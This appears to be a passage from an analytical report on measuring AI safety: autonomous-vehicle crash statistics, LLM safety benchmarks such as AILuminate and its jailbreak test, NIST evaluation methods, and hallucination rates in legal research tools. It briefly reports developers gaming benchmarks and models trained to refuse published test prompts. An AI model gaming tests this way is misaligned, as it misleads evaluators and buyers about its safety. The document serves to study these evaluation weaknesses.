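That car had stopped correctly. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered no. Counting requests for human help as a sign of weak software would attribute this error to the software instead of the assistant.

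In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the known violations happened after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

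### Software updates and pooled mileage

The school-bus fault became a problem through an update, which shows a weakness in adding up miles over several years. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same. A company can replace the software in its whole fleet within two weeks, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly.

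Suppose a new release doubles Waymo's rate of injury crashes. In its first month, the fleet drives 16 million miles and has about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. The rate over all miles since the service started rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million, which would be easy to miss. Looking at that month alone would probably reveal the problem. But a month is far too short to assess the death rate. Even if the new release drives 16 million miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate in RAND's calculation.

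Waymo pools data across software versions because smaller samples have less statistical power, and it notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. It uses separate tests to decide whether a release is ready. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it gives much weaker evidence that the next version will be safe. Outsiders who want to check each version need to know which software was running in each crash, and companies may ask to keep that information confidential.

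Some faults survive many updates. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The resulting recall covers software going back to March 2022 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), so the fault went uncorrected for four years while average crash rates were good. Waymo then restricted where and when its cars drive if flooding is likely. After another recall, over closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. These limits probably make the cars safer, but they change the mix of roads and weather, so the miles driven before and after them aren't fully comparable even if the software stays the same.

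## General safety benchmarks for language models

Nobody records the harm that chatbots cause the way US police forces record car crashes, so developers rely on safety benchmarks to compare language models. A typical benchmark gives a model hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, such as asking for help making a bomb, and measures the share it refuses. There are hundreds of these benchmarks, and developers haven't settled on one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no test protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers applied consistently to the leading models.

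### What the existing benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Cheng Yu and colleagues, reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 of them (81%) test only predefined risks, for example by sending a fixed list of known jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training). Another 33 look for new forms of a known risk, often by generating new attack prompts automatically. Five cover problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, such as how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. Only two search for risks that nobody had anticipated.

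Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because it's hard to write a scoring rule for a failure nobody has imagined. Yu and colleagues searched for papers that used the word "benchmark", so they would have missed exploratory testing published under another name. But a company that relies on benchmarks alone will mostly learn about risks it already knew to look for.

Most of the benchmarks also ignore severity. Of the 210, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. As with the mushroom apps, two models with the same failure rate may differ greatly in how much harm they cause. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels by citing a source such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Without a justification, it's unclear whether a response rated 4 is twice as harmful as one rated 2, so an average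 rating means little.

Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks test only single exchanges, so they can't detect a model that gives dangerous instructions piece by piece over ten innocent-looking questions. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and stopped when additional ones showed no new patterns, so they describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

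A larger 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, by Bean and colleagues, suggests that these weaknesses aren't specific to safety. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were measuring, or none at all, and that slightly fewer than half gave no argument or evidence for their construct validity. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the review also found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter because benchmarks are often small. If a model refuses 90% of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a rival that refuses 91% may be no safer.

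### Adjusting for how common requests are

A refusal rate doesn't show how often users will receive a harmful answer, because some kinds of harmful request are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here is the share of real users' queries that fall into the category. The example takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024 and has since replaced with several newer generations, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't describe a current product.

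| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results don't follow from the formula. For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.009. The paper's appendix gives the refusal rates the other way round, 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the results are 0.0012 and 0.0115. The summary table therefore seems to list the refusal rates and results for these two categories under the wrong headings, but the prevalences under the right ones. With either set of refusal rates, unrefused requests for sexual content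 are six to ten times as common as those for violence, whereas the printed results suggest that those for violence are more common.

The corrected numbers still support the main argument. The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but per million queries the model would fail to refuse at most about 1,500 requests for violent content and at least 9,000 for sexual content.

The adjustment preserves the ranking of models, as Yu and colleagues write, but only within a category. Adding up the categories can change the ranking. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests across the four categories and the smallest Llama 3 model refused 83%. After the adjustment, Opus fails to refuse about 20,000 requests per million queries and Llama about 14,000. The reversal comes entirely from sexual content, which is common and which Llama refused more often. Opus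 did better in the other three categories. If an answer in one of those categories is more than about 15 times as harmful as one with sexual content, Opus is the safer model again. The adjustment leaves out severity, so it can't show which model is safer.

The formula also assumes that the two numbers describe the same kind of request. Benchmark designers write prompts that a model should clearly refuse, while real conversations in the same category may include many milder ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not resemble those of another product. A homework app for teenagers, for example, would probably receive more messages about self-harm than a coding assistant. Prevalence can also change in response to the model, because people who want forbidden answers will go to whichever chatbot provides them.

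Yu and colleagues use a copyright example to show how to include severity. A platform has 1,000 users who each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% are jailbreak attempts, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests under jailbreaks. That makes about 219 failures a year. If 0.2% of them lead to a lawsuit and a typical award is $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

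The paper acknowledges that most jailbreak attempts have nothing to do with copyright, which makes this estimate too high. But an expected cost requires the ordinary average award, and the estimate uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest awards. If the awards roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as the calculation suggests, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. Even for a harm that courts routinely price, the estimate depends heavily on a few rare, expensive cases.

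### Contamination and gaming

A benchmark score is misleading if the model has already seen the test, a problem called contamination. Language models learn from internet text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers, so a high score can reflect memory instead of ability. A developer could also train a model to refuse the published prompts in a safety benchmark. If the model refuses 99% of those but only 85% of new prompts of the same kind, the published score overstates how reliably it refuses, and evaluators would have to write new prompts to find this out.

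Developers have strong commercial reasons to get high scores. Branford and Kraft describe two cases involving tests of ability. In 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a high score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid to have the benchmark created, kept the partnership secret until it announced o3, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company's 2025 results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. These cases don't prove that gaming is widespread, but they show why buyers shouldn't rely on a developer's own scores.

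Benchmarks also become less useful without any cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably. Newer benchmarks were only slightly less likely to be saturated, at about 43% of those less than two years old compared with 55% of those more than five years old. A common test therefore needs an organisation that keeps the questions secret and replaces them regularly.

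### AILuminate

The main industry attempt at such a test is AILuminate. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots for 12 hazards:

- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
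- nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate
- sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, finance, health or law)

Three suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into two equal sets, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official tests. It also holds prompts in reserve, so it can replace old ones and check whether systems do worse on new ones. MLCommons also uses legal terms to prevent gaming. Developers may not train a system to selectively refuse the listed topics, or advertise a grade after changing the safety features of the system that earned it. MLCommons can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules.

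The prompts imitate users who ask directly for something harmful and users who know a few simple tricks, such as pretending to be a safety researcher. Neither kind of user is an expert attacker. Each test is one prompt and one response.

Under AILuminate's scoring rules, a response with medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it contains a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. A chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug could pass if it also tells the user to consult a doctor. The rule makes grading feasible, since checking thousands of answers for accuracy would require experts, but it means that a good grade for specialised advice doesn't reliably indicate that the advice is accurate. AILuminate also doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score.

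### Automated graders and relative grades

People can't read all the responses, so AILuminate uses a group of language models to decide which responses violate its standard. MLCommons trained some of these graders on responses that three people had labelled by majority vote. Using several graders reduces the chance that one of them favours its own developer's systems. MLCommons keeps the graders' details secret, because a developer who had the graders could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

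Ghosh and colleagues designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless responses. This affects the grades, most of which compare a system's violation rate with that of a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights and uses the worse of their results as the reference.

| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference is at 2% |
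|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

Grading errors don't cancel out when a system's violation rate is divided by the reference system's, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors matter less because they affect both systems. False alarms make all systems look more alike. Suppose the graders catch every violation but also flag 3% of harmless responses, and the reference system's true violation rate is 2%. Its measured rate will be 4.9%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% should be graded Very Good, but its measured rate is 3.5%, or 0.7 times the reference, so it gets Good. A system with a true rate of 6% should be graded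 Poor, but its measured rate is 8.8%, only 1.8 times the reference, so it gets Fair.

Grader errors also make the Excellent grade almost unattainable. To earn it on 12,000 prompts, a system can have at most 12 flagged responses, but graders with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag 360 from a perfectly safe system. This may be one reason no system has earned the grade in the published results. Even with perfect graders, the test would be too small to show that a system meets the limit for a single hazard. By the rule of three, a system with no violations in 1,000 prompts could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the limit.

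Nobody has established what violation rate is acceptable, but relative grades give developers a realistic target by comparing their systems with existing ones, and the target gets stricter as the reference improves. However, a system's grade can change even if the system doesn't. If the reference rate falls from 2% to 1%, a system that stays at 2.5% drops from Good to Fair. Buyers may also assume that a Good grade means a system is safe, when it means the system is about as safe as a good small model.

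### The jailbreak test

In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft test of jailbreak resistance, version 0.5. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, rewrote 1,200 of the practice prompts, each with a range of known jailbreak methods, and tested 39 unnamed open-weight systems. The share of acceptable responses fell from 79.9% without jailbreaks to 60.1% with them. Grades fell for 35 systems, including six that dropped two levels.

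The grading scale is lenient. According to MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system could give violating responses up to 23.1% of the time and still be graded Good, which implies that the reference system's violation rate was about 15%.

The grader for this test is a single language model, and it makes many mistakes. When Goel and colleagues checked it against 921 labelled items that they had altered with the jailbreak methods, it missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. The alternatives were worse or had a different weakness. For example, one missed only 11.4% of violations but flagged 75.9% of acceptable responses.

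If these error rates apply to the whole test, the true violation rate can be estimated:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Under attack, the measured rate was 39.9%, so the true rate would be (0.399 − 0.297) / (1 − 0.171 − 0.297), or about 19%. Without jailbreaks, the formula gives a negative number because the measured rate of 20.1% is lower than the false-alarm rate. The grader must therefore wrongly flag responses to ordinary prompts less often than responses to jailbreaks. Some of the 20-point fall in acceptable responses could come from the grader rather than the systems, but the published figures don't show how much.

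The average over jailbreak methods is also a poor guide to risk, because an attacker can keep using whichever method works. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak methods dilute the result, and say the grade isn't an assessment of risk. The draft does show that a model can do well on ordinary prompts and still be vulnerable to attack, although the size of the difference is uncertain. MLCommons says the grader's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

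### AILuminate in 2026

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026. Its AILuminate overview page lists that test as a draft and the original safety test as version 1.0, with results for English and French. MLCommons is also working on a standard for the reliability of AI agents.

In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It is meant to give developers tests before release, versions for particular regions and industries, and a risk label for non-specialist buyers. A label would be convenient, but it would hide the uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe, including error bands that can span more than one grade. Some of the programme's backers also sell the systems it would label, which makes independent checks of the graders more important. Such overlap is common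 in industry standards, and the test needs those companies' expertise and money.

### NIST's work on benchmarks

NIST has responded to these problems with a statistical method, a draft guide, a testing service and a framework for designing assessments.

The statistical method appears in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in the test) from generalised accuracy (its performance on the wider class of similar questions). Suppose model A always answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly and model B always answers the same 152, with 16 questions that only A gets right and 8 that only B gets right. A is certainly better on this test, at 80% to 76%, and repeating the test won't change that. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger class, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 9 percentage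 points, so B could be equally good on the class as a whole.

NIST applied this to 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. To estimate the latter more precisely, NIST used a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the method treats each answer as the result of a model's ability and a question's difficulty:

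ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The method treats each model's ability as a fixed number and the question difficulties as a random sample from a larger population. It gives narrower intervals than a simple average, as long as its assumptions about the questions are right. It can also reveal faulty questions. On one science benchmark, the difficulty the question writers assigned had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models.

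The method also separates inconsistency across questions from inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on the other, they were more likely to answer the same question differently each time. A company can work around a chatbot that always fails on the same topic by sending those questions to a person, but it can't do this when the failures are unpredictable.

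AI 800-3 would improve many published comparisons, but it generalizes results only to questions like those in the test. Applied to AILuminate, it would estimate how a system responds to other prompts the three suppliers might have written, but not how it responds to real users or how much harm its mistakes cause.

NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) collects good practice for defining what a test is for, choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and the guide is meant mainly for technical staff. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

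Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that measuring accuracy isn't enough. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which included consistency and recognising likely failures, hardly improved. They also found that wrong answer keys distorted the results, because a model that was confident and correct was counted as overconfident when the key was wrong. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and report the worst failures as well as the average, since an average counts deleting a database and formatting a table badly as one error each.

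An international group of government bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since built on the NIST draft. Its *Best Practice* advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It warns that automation can lead people to test what a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. This warning applies to AILuminate's rule on disclaimers, because a machine can detect a disclaimer far more easily than a wrong dose. However, *Best Practice* mostly covers tests of ability and excludes adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are a large part of safety testing.

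In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a service that addresses contamination. Organisations provide unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without releasing the data. It plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but the programme began with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to submit its model.

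Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The wrong answer keys that the Princeton researchers describe would be harder to find in a hidden test. Giving independent reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement could probably solve most of this problem. But hiding the questions doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

In its most recent proposal, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST replaces the idea of one test for everyone with a four-stage method that an organisation can use to turn its own objectives into an assessment made up of several "events", much like a decathlon. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's name for all AI testing. NIST published the draft in August as AI 200-2, with comments open until October. A pharmacy chain with a chatbot might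 have pharmacists grade its answers about doses, ask customers to complete realistic tasks, and search its logs for conversations that a person should have taken over. A software company could use the same method and end up with entirely different events.

### One common test or many tailored ones

A tailored assessment can measure things a general benchmark can't. The pharmacy can check whether advice is correct, include questions its customers ask and treat a wrong dose as worse than a rude reply. But its results can't be compared with those of another pharmacy that chose different events. Small organisations may not have the staff to design a good assessment, and an organisation that designs its own test can make it easy. Gasiola and colleagues call this same weakness in the AI Act "risk hacking".

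A common test makes selective reporting harder, lets developers share the work of writing prompts and checking graders, and lets buyers compare products before using them. However, its overall grade weights hazards the same way for everyone, even though different hazards matter to different buyers. Suppose model X gives violating responses to 0.5% of prompts about self-harm and 4% of those about copyright, model Y has the opposite results, and the two do equally well on everything else. They get the same overall grade, but a counselling service should clearly choose X, and a publisher might reasonably choose Y.

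The two approaches work better together. A common benchmark can supply failure rates for each hazard, measured with hidden prompts and graders whose error rates are public. An organisation can then weight those rates by how often its users make each kind of request and how much harm a bad answer would do. The prevalence adjustment is a crude version of this calculation. The organisation would still have to test its finished product, because a different system prompt or filter can change the failure rates.

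The organisation should write down its prevalence and severity estimates before it sees the failure rates, as a bank should set its thresholds before it sees the statistics. Otherwise the publisher could decide that copyright matters less after learning that the cheaper model copies more. Once the product is in use, the organisation can estimate prevalence from its own logs, and it will need to update those estimates as its users change. Severity is harder to estimate, and neither AILuminate's grades nor NIST's statistical method provides a way to do it.

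## False answers from legal research tools

Safety benchmarks mostly count refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. Errors are harder to count when a system writes several paragraphs that mix right and wrong statements. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over such errors. Their brief was full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Such invented or false material is commonly called a hallucination.

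LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the US. Both sell AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. These tools search a legal database for relevant documents, then give the documents and the user's question to a language model, which uses the documents to write an answer. LexisNexis advertised its tool's linked citations as "hallucination-free".

### The Stanford test

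Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick ones they already knew the tools would fail. Eighty questions were about general law, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024, the team pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

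Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information, and checked the sources of correct answers. For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, which doesn't support that statement. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if its sources didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

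| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. With about 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is 5 to 7 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Lexis and Westlaw. The grading adds some uncertainty. Another grader independently checked 48 of the answers and reached the same verdict on 41. That is good agreement for legal questions, but the 15% on which the graders differed is nearly as large as the share that Lexis+ AI got wrong.

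Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. Other answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. Such errors are probably more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the answer.

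### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include the Westlaw tool. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, an executive objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't built for, and that it was designed to decline many of their questions. This was a fair point about Ask Practical Law AI, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. It then granted access, and LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

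Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to its answers in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), it used hundreds of questions like those its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company reserved the word "hallucination" for fabrications, which it said it rarely saw, and said that inaccuracies often appear alongside the right answer.

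Stricter rules about sources can't explain the whole gap between 42% and 90%. Even if every incomplete Westlaw answer had been acceptable, the lower figure would rise only to 67%. The rest must come from harder questions, a different definition of error, or both. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers receive false answers in practice. Only the companies know what lawyers ask. When Artificial Lawyer asked Thomson Reuters whether it would publish its tests, the company mentioned early talks about a consortium to develop benchmarks.

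In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested a much lower rate. It defended "hallucination-free" by saying that the promise covered linked citations, which users can click to open the document. The link to the wrong judge's case meets that definition because it opens a document.

The study refuted the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, but its percentages are now out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in April 2024, before the study appeared. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17–33% in the present tense as the rate for legal research systems.

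### Tests since 2024

The most recent independent comparison of legal research tools seems to be *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law and compared their answers with those of a group of lawyers. All four tools scored higher than the lawyers but had difficulty with questions covering several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

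In a press release, Alexi gives its accuracy as 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. The lawyers' baseline is the test's main advance over the Stanford study, which had none, because a 20% error rate looks different if lawyers get 29% wrong. But the 80% can't be compared with the 65% for Lexis+ AI, because the questions differed and Vals AI scored citations separately from accuracy. Accuracy makes up half of the overall score, so in principle a clear, well-cited answer could be wrong and still get up to half the marks.

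Neither of the market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, opted in to the test, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Thomson Reuters had taken part in an earlier Vals AI study of other legal tasks. As with New York's bias audits, companies can choose whether to appear in the published results, so the results may look better than the market as a whole.

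The tests also predate large improvements in language models. Vals AI ran them in July 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Today's tools probably make fewer errors, but there seems to be no public test from 2026 showing how many fewer, or how the Westlaw and Lexis tools now compare.

### Errors per question and per answer

The ranking of two tools can depend on whether their errors are divided by the number of questions asked or the number answered. Suppose an evaluator asks tools A and B the same 100 questions, and A answers all of them while B declines 40. A's errors are divided by 100 under either method, but B's are divided by 100 under the first and 60 under the second.

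| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 6 |
| Errors per question | 20% | 6% |
| Errors per answer | 20% | 10% |
| Correct answers delivered | 80 | 54 |

Tool B makes less than a third as many errors per question as Tool A and half as many per answer, but Tool A gives 26 more correct answers. A tool that declined every question would make no errors per question but would be useless.

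In the Stanford study, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often per question as Lexis+ AI, but it gave complete answers to only 38% of the questions. About 47% of those answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, which covered the first version of the study, noted that Ask Practical Law AI did about as badly as GPT-4 by this measure.

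Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, because they make more statements that could be wrong. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would contain an error. Length alone could explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools. Lawyers still have to check everything in a long answer, so an evaluator should report errors both per answer and per statement.

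The choice between A and B depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Switching from B to A brings 26 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may well be true for a lawyer who checks every source. B is probably the better choice for a tenant without a lawyer, who can't check the answers and might miss a court deadline because of a wrong one.

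### Credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks don't count a wrong answer as worse than no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason false answers persist. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

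Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

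This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best strategy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9.

Under the usual scoring, tool A beats tool B by 80 points to 54. With t = 0.5, A still leads by 60 to 48. With t = 0.9, A falls to −100 and B scores 0. The order changes at t = 0.65, where a wrong answer loses about 1.9 points, the same break-even value as before. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. A might do much better at t = 0.9 if it could decline the questions it was least sure of.

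They also want the penalty added to the main benchmarks, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test whose results conflict with the scores they advertise. The proposal is sensible, but it is supported by theory and a survey of benchmarks, not by an experiment showing that models trained under the new scoring hallucinate less. It also works best for short answers, because with a 350-word legal answer that reaches the right conclusion but includes one bad citation, someone has to decide whether to deduct nine points.

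Adoption looks slow. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), published two months later, lists eight of the most cited benchmarks as still giving no credit for uncertainty, all among the ten that Kalai and colleagues had examined. Legal tests vary in how they treat refusals. The Stanford team recorded them separately, and for questions with a false premise it accepted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. Alexi advertises its 99% response rate as an advantage over ChatGPT, which declined about four times as often, but whether that is an advantage depends on how many of the additional answers were right.

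### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of AI errors in real legal work. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some unconfirmed cases he includes at his discretion. It held 129 cases in spring 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

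This eighteenfold growth is not a rise in the error rate, because the count has no denominator:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share that courts detect and write about

Suppose lawyers and litigants use AI to prepare 100,000 filings in one year, 1% of the filings contain invented cases, and courts discuss 10% of those in writing. The database gains 100 entries. In a later year, people prepare a million filings with AI, 0.2% contain invented cases, and courts discuss half of those. The database gains 1,000 entries, although the error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

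A fall in the count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but older cases also keep turning up. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted only 712 at the end of December. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin has since found more than 200 additional cases from before 2026, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

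Detection also varies by country. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 listed cases were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 the same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the count also doesn't measure how reliable lawyers' specialist tools are. Judges are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real case that doesn't support the argument.

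*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is 1.3 per 1,000 of all the references checked, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the 111 million include references from other years. Researchers could estimate the rate of invented cases in court filings in the same way, by looking up every citation in a random sample. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, already offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. People would still have to read the real cases to find claims that the cases don't support.

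### What a shared legal benchmark would need

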